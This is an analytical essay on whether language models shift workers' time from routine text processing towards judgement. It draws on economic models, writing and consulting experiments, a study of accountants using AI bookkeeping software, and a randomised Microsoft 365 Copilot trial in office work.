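# Do language models free people for judgement? Evidence on how work changes in firms

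## The claim that automation frees people for judgement, and how to test it

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to read, summarise and write. OpenAI made one available to the public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and firms have since brought similar tools into accounts departments, call centres, clinics and personnel offices. Managers tend to argue that the software will take over repetitive reading, writing and data entry, so staff will have more time for decisions.

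The claim is that people will have less work to do and that more of the work they keep will involve making decisions. Either can happen without the other. A firm that dismisses the clerks whose typing the software now does has reduced the work people do, but it has not moved anyone into making decisions. If it instead keeps the clerks and fills the time saved with difficult cases, they use more judgement but work no less than before.

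Some people who sell the models predict something harsher. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* quotes and disputes this forecast. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the International Labour Organization, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. These executives forecast that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees surveyed in parallel expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent.

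Testing the claim requires distinguishing repetitive text processing from judgement-heavy work. Repetitive text processing is the routine reading, sorting, summarising, drafting or entering of text and records, much the same from one item to the next. Judgement-heavy work requires a person to weigh context, choose among options and answer for the choice. Work must meet all three conditions, so a clerk who clicks "approve" on whatever the software suggests, without weighing anything, is not doing judgement-heavy work. Most jobs include both kinds of work, and even a single activity such as writing emails can include both. An email that confirms a meeting is repetitive, while one that refuses a long-standing customer a refund may not be. The claim therefore predicts task reallocation, a change in how a worker's hours are divided among the tasks of the job.

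### Where a saved hour can go

An office worker with a 40-hour week might spend 16 hours on repetitive text processing and the other 24 on meetings, phone calls and whatever judgement the job requires. If a new tool halves the text work, the gross time saved, meaning the reduction in time spent on the task itself, is 8 hours. But somebody has to prompt the tool and read and correct its output. If that takes 3 hours, the net time saved is 5 hours, and a firm that planned on 8 has overestimated the saving by 3.

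Those hours can go to quite different places, and only some of them keep either promise.

| Where the time goes | Less work for people? | More judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement-heavy work | No, the week is as long as before | Yes |
| More of the same text work | No | No |
| Checking the tool's output | No, and it uses up part of the gross saving | Only if the checker is able and willing to reject the output |
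| Other new tasks, such as writing rules for the tool | No | Sometimes |
| Leisure on the job | Yes, within the same paid hours | No |
| Shorter hours | Yes | No extra hours of it, but a larger share of the week |
| Fewer staff | Yes, in total | Not by itself |

New tasks are those that exist only because the tool is in use. Checking is one of them, but it has its own row because it uses up some of the time saved before anyone can redeploy the rest. Leisure is on the list because Merola and colleagues name it as one of the main ways workers in national surveys use the saved time.

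In the row on shorter hours, the firm sends our worker home five hours early each week. The 24 hours of other work then rise from 60 per cent of the week to 69 per cent, so the job appears to have shifted towards judgement, even though the worker spends no more hours on it.

How much of the saved time workers keep depends on staffing. Ten such workers save 50 hours a week between them, equal to one and a quarter full-time jobs. Work that used to take them 400 hours now takes 350. If the firm keeps all ten, each has five hours a week for something else. If it cuts one post, the remaining nine supply 360 hours, which leaves just over one spare hour each. If it cuts two, the remaining eight supply only 320 hours, so each must take on nearly four more hours of work a week. This is work intensification, which means more tasks, a faster pace or fewer pauses within the working day, or a longer day.

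Suppose a researcher surveys the nine who stayed after the first cut. Each reports spending about 28 hours a week on things other than text and checking, up from 24, because they have divided their former colleague's work among them. That looks like a large move towards better work, but the team as a whole has gained only 10 such hours, from 240 to 250. A study that follows only the people still in the job can therefore seem to confirm the claim in a firm that used most of the time saved to cut staff.

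### Why it matters which tasks go

A popular way to forecast how AI will change work is to measure exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. Past forecasts of this kind give reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that machines would automate the work of accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. As Silicon Continent points out, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million accountants and auditors a decade later and projected further growth. Economists have several explanations of what exposure scores leave out.

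*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people used to perform, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people have an advantage in. Reviewing a chatbot's drafts is only one example of such a task. New tasks always raise the demand for labour, but they may not keep pace with displacement. From industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that they did not over the three decades before the paper. Displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. If they are right, people can spend the time that software frees on better work only where such work exists, and the software may not create it.

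Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask instead which of a job's tasks the machine removes. In their model, a job combines easy and hard tasks, and whoever holds it must be able to do all the tasks that aren't automated. Expertise earns higher pay because it limits who can do the job. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Removing the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers pay and raises employment.

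Their running example is two clerical jobs that computers changed. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as flagging when an item fell below the government support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation similarly automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to more drivers on lower wages.

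Accounting clerks are the encouraging case for the claim that automation frees people for judgement. Their tedious tasks were automated, and the work that remained took more expertise and paid better, but nearly a third of the jobs disappeared.

The pattern holds beyond the two examples. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations, scoring a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. The measure is clever but indirect, and they concede that the clerks' case may have another explanation, which is that firms didn't need more bookkeeping once it became cheap. Their evidence also concerns earlier software, which followed explicit rules. Language models can draft things that used to take training, so there is no reason to assume that they will remove only the easy part of a job. A first draft that is routine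 for a senior lawyer may be the most expert work a junior lawyer does in a week.

Deskilling can mean that a job comes to require less skill, as happened with the inventory clerks. It can also mean that the worker loses skill, which can happen even when the job looks as demanding as before.

Both models assume that a machine can take a task out of a job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines the cost of doing so. In its two-task model, AI can either assist with one task or perform it alone while a person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the bundle of tasks is weak. AI takes over one task, the job narrows, and people lose work unless lower prices lead customers to buy much more. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work while the person stays involved in all of it.

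Garicano explains in the Silicon Continent essay what makes a bundle strong. One source is unpredictable demand. A customer's call about a simple bug may uncover a much harder problem with the account, and handing callers back and forth between software and staff is costly. Another is shared responsibility. If AI drafts a document that a person signs and it turns out to be wrong, clients and regulators want somebody to blame. Tasks may also belong together because doing one makes a person better at the other. For example, a radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better.

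That last point applies to the 3 hours of checking in the example above. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) imagines a programmer who used to spend half the day writing code and half debugging it. A language model now writes the code. If people debug their own code faster than someone else's, debugging gets harder and takes up some of the time saved. An accountant who no longer enters the invoices may likewise find it harder to work out why something in the ledger looks odd.

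Travel agents' work was a weak bundle of tasks, and online booking took away the searching and ticketing. Employment is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved into the more interesting work of planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

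*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle of tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. In such a firm, a manager may truthfully say that the tool frees up time for decisions, but asking only current staff would miss the assistant whose job was eliminated.

### Two experiments from 2023

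The earliest experiments with ChatGPT tested how people work when a language model does the drafting. They used models that are now several generations old, so the error rates and time savings they measured are out of date, but how people used the output is still instructive.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals two short writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them received access to ChatGPT between the tasks. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results blind. The later version of the paper reports on 453 participants in January and February 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent, from 27 minutes to about 17, and raised quality by 18 per cent.

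Participants also estimated how they had divided their time. Without ChatGPT, they spent about a quarter of it on brainstorming, half on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. This is the finding that best fits the idea that routine work gives way to judgement, but the increase in editing time was small. Editing took just under 7 of the 27 minutes spent without ChatGPT and about 8.5 of the 17 minutes spent with it. On these averages, the writers spent about two more minutes editing and over nine fewer minutes drafting.

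Even the two minutes are doubtful. The researchers took a snapshot of each participant's text every minute. Among those who said they had edited ChatGPT's output, activity lasted only 3.3 minutes on average after a large block of text appeared, and for most of them it lasted two minutes or less. The changes were mostly superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. It is unclear how many participants did not edit at all, because the working paper of March 2023 gives 68 per cent and the later text gives 33 per cent. Longer editing did not go with higher grades. The snapshots could not record silent reading, but if participants were weighing every sentence, their work still scored no better than raw ChatGPT output.

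The tasks may have required little judgement, because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not depend on precise facts or on knowledge of a particular firm. Noy and Zhang expect that the need to check facts would reduce the time saved in a real job.

A larger experiment did include a task that required judgement. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group and 758 of its consultants, using the version of GPT-4 from the end of April 2023. About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with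 GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

GPT-4 helped everyone on the shoe tasks. Consultants who used it completed about 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and received grades roughly a third higher.

The brand case went differently, as the researchers had intended. They designed it so that the spreadsheet looked complete but details in the interviews pointed to another answer. GPT-4 would miss that answer if a consultant merely pasted the materials in. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 plus the overview. (The gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant, so it is not strong evidence that the overview did harm.) The drop in accuracy with GPT-4 reflects over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when one's own knowledge or the available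 evidence, here the interview notes, should have led one to reject it.

Two other results matter more for the claim than the drop in accuracy. Consultants with AI spent about 26 to 31 minutes on the brand case, compared with 38 minutes for those without it. The case called for judgement, but they did not spend the time they saved on it. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones. A manager who reviewed such a memo for quality without reading the interviews would be reassured by how well it was argued, even if its recommendation was wrong.

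The experiment used a single case, chosen because the model would fail at it, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. It measures what skilled people do when the AI is wrong, but not how often the AI is wrong. A 2026 model might well solve this case. Better models make their errors on harder cases, where reviewers may find them more difficult to spot, but an experiment from 2023 cannot show whether reviewers would then do better or worse.

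### What each kind of study can show

Both experiments were randomised trials. Because chance decides who is offered the tool, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a later difference between them can be attributed to the tool. Such trials usually report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool, counting people who never used it. In Noy and Zhang's trial, that was a saving of 11 minutes. But a fifth of those offered ChatGPT did not use it on the task, and some of the control group did, so the offer raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing 11 minutes by 0.6 or 0.7 gives 16 to 18 minutes, a rough estimate of the saving for people who used the tool because they were offered it. This calculation is valid only if the offer affected the time taken solely through use of the tool. A firm that wants to know what giving every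 employee a licence will achieve needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some employees won't use the tool.

Trials measure gross time savings and errors well, but they are poor at showing how people use the time they save, because most end when the task does. The writers in Noy and Zhang's trial finished sooner. The consultants given the shoe task had to stay until time was up, with a long final question to keep them busy. Neither group had a manager who could assign more work or cut a job.

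The setting also affects the size of the gain. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 per cent in experiments inside working organisations, and generally less in natural experiments, where an outside event gave the tool to some people and not others. They also found that over 70 per cent of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled the early studies and found an average gain of 17 per cent, with some evidence of larger effects in experiments than elsewhere. These percentages don't predict the gain for a whole job, because a tool may speed up only part of the work, such as 16 hours of a 40-hour week.

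Firms more often have a before-and-after comparison. If text processing in a department falls from 16 hours a week to 11 in the year after a tool arrives, the tool may have caused the drop, or the year may have been quiet. A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that did not. If a similar department without the tool went from 16 hours to 14, the estimated saving is 3 hours rather than 5. This estimate is reliable only if hours in both departments would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Departments that volunteer for new software are often already changing in other ways, and more data cannot fully solve that problem. The advantage of these studies is that they can run for years in real workplaces, long enough for a firm to redraw jobs or stop hiring.

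Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. People can say whether they enjoy the work more and roughly what they do all day. They are less reliable on how many minutes a task takes, as the gap between reported and recorded editing suggests, and hardly anyone can say how long it would have taken without the tool. Payroll records are better for showing whether hours or staff numbers have fallen, and software logs are better for measuring checking, at least where it leaves a trace. Asking workers is usually the only way to find out about leisure on the job, and they have some reason not to tell their employer.

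## Accountants: less data entry, more review and client contact

In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT tried to measure whether language models move accountants from data entry to judgement. They combined surveys of 277 accountants with hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. The surveys ran in November 2024 and March 2025, so the results concern the tools of that time. The trade press quotes figures from the May 2025 working paper. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published a version in 2026.

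### How a transaction reaches an accountant

When a company pays a bill, somebody has to decide which account in its general ledger the payment belongs to, such as rent, software or staff meals. Most of these decisions are much the same as last month's. *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie's early summary of the project, reports that the software they studied classifies transactions by account, reconciles accounts and records accruals. An accrual enters a cost in the month the company incurred it, even if the invoice hasn't arrived, so it often requires an estimate.

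Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), whose author works with the invoice-software vendor PredictAP, describes how such software usually divides the work with staff. Suppose a property company receives a plumber's invoice. The software reads it and predicts what a clerk would otherwise type in: the vendor, the building and the ledger account. It bases these predictions partly on how accountants coded the company's earlier invoices, and attaches a confidence score, such as 90 per cent for the vendor. If the score is too low, a person approves or corrects the entry. The system then learns from the corrections, and PredictAP retrains its models on them every day.

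The software in Choi and Xie's study also gives each classification a confidence score, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* These scores can spare accountants most of the checking. *AI explained*, a primer for accountants, points out that if a chatbot books 30 per cent of transactions wrongly and nothing marks the errors, somebody may have to review every transaction.

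A bookkeeper might have 1,000 transactions a month, of which the software gives 900 an average confidence score of 98 per cent and the other 100 an average of 60 per cent. If the scores are accurate, the first group contains 18 errors and the second contains 40. At half a minute each, checking every transaction takes over eight hours. Checking only the second group takes 50 minutes and can catch 40 of the 58 errors, which saves the firm more than seven hours a month but leaves 18 errors in the books.

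Scores can also be accurate on average and still lead people to check the wrong transactions. Northeastern University notes that a score of 90 per cent should mean that nine in ten "comparable" predictions are right, but invoices differ in so many ways that it is unclear which are comparable. In the example, 50 of the 900 high-scoring transactions might belong to a new client with unusual bookkeeping rules. If the software gets 10 of those wrong and only 8 of the other 850, its accuracy across all 900 is still 98 per cent, but more than half of the errors come from one client, and nobody is checking that client's transactions.

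Even a good confidence score helps only if the person reviewing the case knows something the software doesn't. In an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in general, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), confidence scores made people better at judging when to trust the AI but had little effect on the accuracy of the final decisions. One likely reason is that people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

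### How much time moved

According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs*, the survey asked accountants about the clients they saw, their billable hours, their tasks and their use of AI over three consecutive working weeks. The main results combine these answers with the companies' records.

| Outcome | AI users compared with non-users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower, for extensive users | Survey |
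| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Survey |
| Billable hours | 21% more | Survey |
| Number of ledger accounts in use | 12% more | Company records |
| Monthly close | 7.5 days sooner | Company records |

Summaries of the study differ on whether the 8.5 is a percentage or a number of percentage points. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that users spend 8.5 per cent less time on routine processing, but the working paper, as quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), gives a fall of 8.5 percentage points. For someone who enters data for 12 hours of a 40-hour week, the first would save about an hour and the second 3.4 hours. Choi and Xie's own conversion, about 3.5 hours a week, confirms that the fall is in percentage points, because a cut of 8.5 per cent could save that much only for someone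 who did data entry for 41 hours a week.

The 3.4-hour saving is also for extensive users. According to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*, the average accountant in the survey used AI tools a few times a week, and only about a tenth relied on them daily. A firm that buys everyone a licence should expect a smaller average saving, at least at first.

The survey measured shares of time, and a share can fall because the rest of the week grows. If AI users work longer weeks, as their higher billable hours might suggest, the saving in hours is smaller. At 44 hours a week, 21.5 per cent is about 9.5 hours of data entry, so the saving from the original 12 hours is 2.5 hours rather than 3.4. Longer weeks are unlikely to explain the whole change, though, because somebody who still did 12 hours of data entry would have to work about 56 hours a week for that to be 21.5 per cent of their time.

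Accountants who used AI spent correspondingly more time on communication with clients and on quality assurance. Firms promise this kind of shift, and the study is useful because it shows where the time went. But both categories include routine work as well as judgement. Talking to a client can mean advising on whether the business can afford to hire or chasing a missing receipt, and quality assurance can mean working out why a margin has fallen or checking the software's classifications.

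If much of the extra quality assurance is checking of the second kind, the 3.4 hours are closer to a gross saving than a net one. Resourceful Finance Pro quotes one respondent as saying that AI reduces routine work but "also requires constant review and validation". That review may still call for judgement, since the accountant has to answer for the books, but it is not the free time for advice that "high-value tasks" suggests.

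### More clients in a week, but not more clients

The 55 per cent figure is the study's most quoted result and the easiest to misread. It sounds as if an accountant with 20 clients could take on 11 more. Yet CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that AI users did not have significantly more unique clients overall. The likelier meaning is that they dealt with more of their existing clients in any given week. An accountant with 20 clients might work on 14 of them in a week instead of 9, so that each client gets attention about every ten days rather than every sixteen. (A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, particularly in a survey of this size.)

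If AI users support 55 per cent more clients a week with 21 per cent more billable hours, each client takes up about 22 per cent less billable time in a week when the accountant works on its books. But if the total number of clients is about the same, each client pays for roughly 21 per cent more hours over the whole period. These rough calculations from averages also suggest that clients received more service, or at least larger bills, rather than the same service in fewer hours.

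This could intensify the accountants' work. Serving fourteen clients in a week means more switching between sets of books and more people expecting a reply. Choi and Xie interpret the extra billable hours as previously "non-productive time" that AI turned into client work. Some of that time was presumably administration that is unlikely to be missed, but some may have been training or a break between difficult jobs. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that most of the accountants surveyed expected AI to improve their job satisfaction, including their work-life balance. That is some evidence against a heavier load, though weaker than a record of hours worked would be.

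The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An accountant who gives ten clients four hours each would need 22 more hours to give five and a half more clients the same time, but less data entry frees only 3.4 hours. The tool may save time elsewhere too, and many client contacts are short, but the measured shift in tasks seems unlikely to explain most of the 55 per cent. Accountants who already handled many clients a week may have been keener to use AI.

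### Faster and more detailed books

The results from company records do not depend on accountants' memories. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports that accountants took about 21.6 days on average to complete the monthly close, the work of finalising a month's accounts. With AI, they finished 7.5 days sooner, a reduction of 35 per cent. Earlier accounts can help a small business notice a shortage of cash before it becomes serious.

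Closing the books a week sooner doesn't mean that accountants do a week's less work, however, because much of a close can consist of waiting for a client to send documents or for a colleague to finish another set of books. Software that sends a request for a missing invoice on the second of the month instead of the tenth could bring the close forward by days while saving the accountant only minutes.

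The ledgers were more detailed in that AI users sorted transactions into 12 per cent more accounts. Murray gives the example of dividing payroll costs into bonuses, benefits and meals. Owners can learn more from such books if the entries are right, but the measure counts accounts without testing whether each transaction is in the correct one. The count would also rise if software wrongly recorded lunches in a travel account that the company had never used before. CFO Brew quotes Choi and Xie as writing that better reporting also depends on error management, good input data and "careful human supervision".

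### Who steps in when the software is unsure

Experience affected how accountants supervised the software. More experienced accountants tended to intervene when its confidence was low. Less experienced colleagues more often accepted its suggestions unchanged, even when it had marked them as uncertain, and Murray reports that they gained less from the tool. In the example of 1,000 transactions, a junior who approves all 100 low-scoring entries catches none of the 40 errors among them, so the firm has paid for a human review that did not change its books.

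Juniors can also trust the software too little. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may "under-utilize the AI's suggestions", which wastes time on entries that the software would have got right. Experience seems to give accountants a better sense of when to trust the tool, rather than a general suspicion of it.

The pattern across tasks fits this explanation. In the working paper, accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6 per cent more for categorising transactions, which is repetitive, and 3 per cent less for accruals, which call for estimates. Both differences are small, and they may partly arise because firms give senior staff different clients and duties.

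Accepting a low-score suggestion is not always over-reliance. If the software suggests a category with 60 per cent confidence and a new bookkeeper would guess right half the time, the bookkeeper does better to accept the suggestion. The bookkeeper's failing, if there is one, is not asking the client or a senior colleague. Asking takes time, and juniors have little reason to do it if their firm measures them by how many entries they clear. Northeastern University suggests that software could help by showing the reviewer a similar invoice that accountants coded differently, so that the reviewer has to work out how the two differ. Building a system that does this reliably is still a research problem.

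Choi and Xie also ran a small pilot experiment with paid incentives, in which participants were randomly assigned AI help. Those who received it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself improves the work, but the task was narrow, and AI could still introduce errors that people would not have made alone, even if accuracy improves on average. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' concern that accountants still tend to follow the AI when it proposes "diverging categories for uncertain transactions". Murray likewise describes early evidence that AI errors can pass through human review. Neither source gives a figure for how often this happens.

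When a junior approves a wrong entry, the error may have lasting effects. Systems of the kind Northeastern University describes learn from the record of past coding, which then includes that entry.

### Whether the software caused the gains

Apart from the pilot, the results compare accountants who use AI with those who don't, and nobody assigned them to either group. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in the trial registry, where they list the experiment as a way to deal with accounting firms in the field data having chosen to use AI. Firms with orderly records and prompt clients may find the software easiest to adopt, and they would close their books early even without it. A growing practice may buy the software because it has more client work than it can handle. In either case, an advantage that already existed would look like an effect of AI.

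The researchers originally planned a stronger design. Their first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), described a randomised controlled trial. By April 2025 the description had changed to field data from a partner firm and a planned experiment with about 300 people: 50 accountants with AI, 50 without it and 200 who would answer surveys. The early project summary also includes a plan to use the software's staggered introduction for a difference-in-differences comparison between the first firms to receive it and those still waiting. That comparison would still mislead if firms adopted the software just as their business was picking up.

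The sample is another problem. Nine of the surveyed accountants work for the partner, a San Francisco firm that builds and licenses the software, and nearly all the others use its product, so people who tried the software and gave it up would mostly be missing. It is also odd that only 38 per cent of the accountants had integrated AI into their work if nearly all of them use AI-based software. Perhaps many use the product without its AI features, or do not think of it as AI.

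MIT Sloan reports that only about 10 per cent of those surveyed had never experimented with AI, which is roughly 28 people. A comparison with "non-users" therefore either relies on a very small group or counts occasional users as non-users.

The best-supported conclusion is that some accountants who use AI heavily spend less of their time on data entry and more on clients and review. The 55 per cent and 21 per cent figures are much less reliable as estimates of what would happen if a firm introduced the software, because they come from self-reports by people who chose to use it. Danish register data, which also cover accountants, can be used to check whether such changes show up in pay and hours.

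### What later evidence adds

Newer models can do more of the bookkeeping, but they were far from reliable in a test from July 2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 tasks, which 42 accounting experts helped to build, set in ten invented companies at month-end. The companies' files contained deliberate traps, such as contradictory documents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Accountants using these models for such work would still have had to check nearly everything, though developers have since released stronger ones.

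The results by task fit poorly with the idea that software takes the routine work and leaves people the judgement. Accruals and supporting schedules were the hardest category, as the senior accountants' habits would suggest, and Claude Fable 5 met 51.0 per cent of the criteria there, but it met only 58.6 per cent on data entry. Posting a bill correctly can require reading seven files and noticing that two of them disagree. Much of what firms call data entry may require more judgement than the name implies, and the accountant who hands it over has to supply that judgement during review.

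Investment bank analysts who forecast companies' earnings do work related to accounting, and the time AI freed for them does seem to have gone to tasks that are hard to automate. *Beyond Automation*, by Shanthikumar and Yoo, found that where banks invested in AI, analysts issued forecasts sooner after annual reports came out, took part in more earnings calls and covered new firms and industries. The paper concludes that the analysts used the time to gather private information. It found consistent results when Morgan Stanley introduced its own generative AI research tool. The main results are associations, because banks choose when to invest, but gathering private information is closer to the promised shift towards judgement than more checking would be.

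Companies that employ accountants may use the saving differently. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of about 6,800 public companies and more than 76 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2023. When a company hired one specialist who combined AI with accounting, it advertised about five fewer jobs that required accounting skills. Companies that used more AI in accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid less for audits. There was no meaningful change in how often they had to correct their accounts.

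The study covers AI from before generative models, and it measures job advertisements rather than dismissals. Companies that hire AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons. Still, the study can detect a fall in hiring, which Choi and Xie's survey of working accountants could not. John Gallemore, one of the researchers, suggests that a firm that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need "two to oversee the process". Those two would have to recognise the entries that the software gets wrong, and juniors in Choi and Xie's study were worse at this than seniors. With fewer junior posts, fewer people would have the chance to learn this skill. At one accounting firm, even established staff lost skills after handing the work to software.

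## Office workers: less email, and what happens when firms redesign jobs

Choi and Xie's accountants mostly decided for themselves whether to use AI, so it is hard to know what the software caused. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in general office work. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms randomly chose which of 7,137 employees would receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The researchers tracked what these employees did over six months.

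The November 2025 revision reports that 80 per cent of the workers given Copilot used it. In the second half of the trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside their regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. But Microsoft would presumably have preferred to show that its tool transforms jobs, so its interests are unlikely to explain why the researchers found no change in tasks.

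### What the logs recorded

At the time, each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences. Participating firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random and to put forward at least twice as many workers as there were random licences, so that at least half would go without. Workers who received Copilot did not have to use it. Most participants seem to have been analysts, project managers and similar staff in the early or middle part of their careers. Their firms chose them and may have favoured keen workers.

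Copilot could summarise a chain of emails, flag the ones that needed a reply and draft an answer. In a video meeting, it could produce notes or tell a latecomer what people had discussed in the last ten minutes. Microsoft's programs logged when each worker opened an email, joined a meeting or edited a document, so the data did not depend on workers' memories or guesses. But the researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether the emails got better or worse, or whether a document took any judgement. The logs also did not cover phone calls, conversations or work in other companies' software.

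The email figure is also only a rough measure of time spent on email. The researchers counted a stretch of time as email if the worker opened messages no more than 15 minutes apart. Someone who glances at an email every ten minutes for an hour is therefore recorded as spending about an hour on email, even if they spent most of it writing a report. If Copilot's summaries make half of those glances unnecessary, the gaps grow to 20 minutes and much of the hour no longer counts as email. Some of the measured saving may therefore reflect fewer interruptions rather than less work. Having fewer interruptions is useful, but it doesn't free up as much time as the figure suggests.

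### Why the saving is 1.3, 2 or 3.6 hours

The May 2025 version gives quite different numbers. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (the intention-to-treat effect), while regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent.

Both figures come from the same data. Suppose a firm gives Copilot to 100 workers, who together save 129 hours a week. In the May version, regular users were people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and being offered the tool raised their share by about 36 percentage points. Dividing 129 hours among 36 people gives an average of about 3.6 hours each. If the 80 people who used Copilot at all count as users, the average is 1.6 hours. The November figure of two hours uses something like this wider definition but covers only the later months, so the numbers need not match exactly.

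The May calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users. But the average worker with Copilot used it in 41 per cent of weeks, just short of the threshold for regular use, and presumably saved some time too, so the estimate of 3.6 hours is probably too high. An earlier abstract by Dillon and colleagues, covering 6,000 workers, put the saving at 3 hours for users and 1.4 for everyone offered the tool. The estimate for users has ranged from 2 to 3.6 hours across versions, but the estimate for everyone offered the tool hardly changed between the two versions that give it.

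### Where the email time went

Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, and just as quickly. Of the 3.6 hours they saved each week, about 50 minutes came from evenings and other times outside their usual working day. This is one of the few findings in the literature that suggests people worked less, and it comes from logs rather than from what workers told their employer. Averaged over everyone offered the tool, the saving outside usual hours was only 18 minutes a week.

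Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, which is any block of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. The measure doesn't show whether workers spent that time on a difficult decision, a spreadsheet or a break. Concentration time rose by more than the time spent on email during the day fell, because workers who dealt with email in fewer sittings had fewer gaps too short to count.

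Hardly any of this time appears in the logs as other work. Time in meetings, time in Word and the number of documents people completed didn't change significantly, though small shifts are possible. Only 2,525 of the workers used Word enough to be worth studying, and the estimate for regular users is compatible with anything from ten minutes less writing a week to nearly 40 minutes more.

Documents that several people edited were finished about three days sooner than the average of 12 days when a regular Copilot user led the work. As with the accountants' monthly close, this is a reduction in elapsed days, not in time spent working.

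### Why the tasks stayed the same

The researchers' preferred explanation is that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need others' agreement to change meetings and responsibilities. A worker with Copilot can read a summary instead of 30 messages, but can't shorten the Monday meeting without persuading the other attendees. Workers with Copilot also became slightly more likely to arrive late at meetings or leave early, which supports this explanation because they can do either without others' agreement.

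Two effects may also have cancelled out. If automatic notes make meetings more useful, some people will hold more of them while others skip them. Dillon and colleagues doubt this, because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed. Yet *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by Dillon, Jaffe, Sida Peng and Alexia Cambon, found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as where it rose. The average of roughly zero may therefore combine opposite responses to the same tool.

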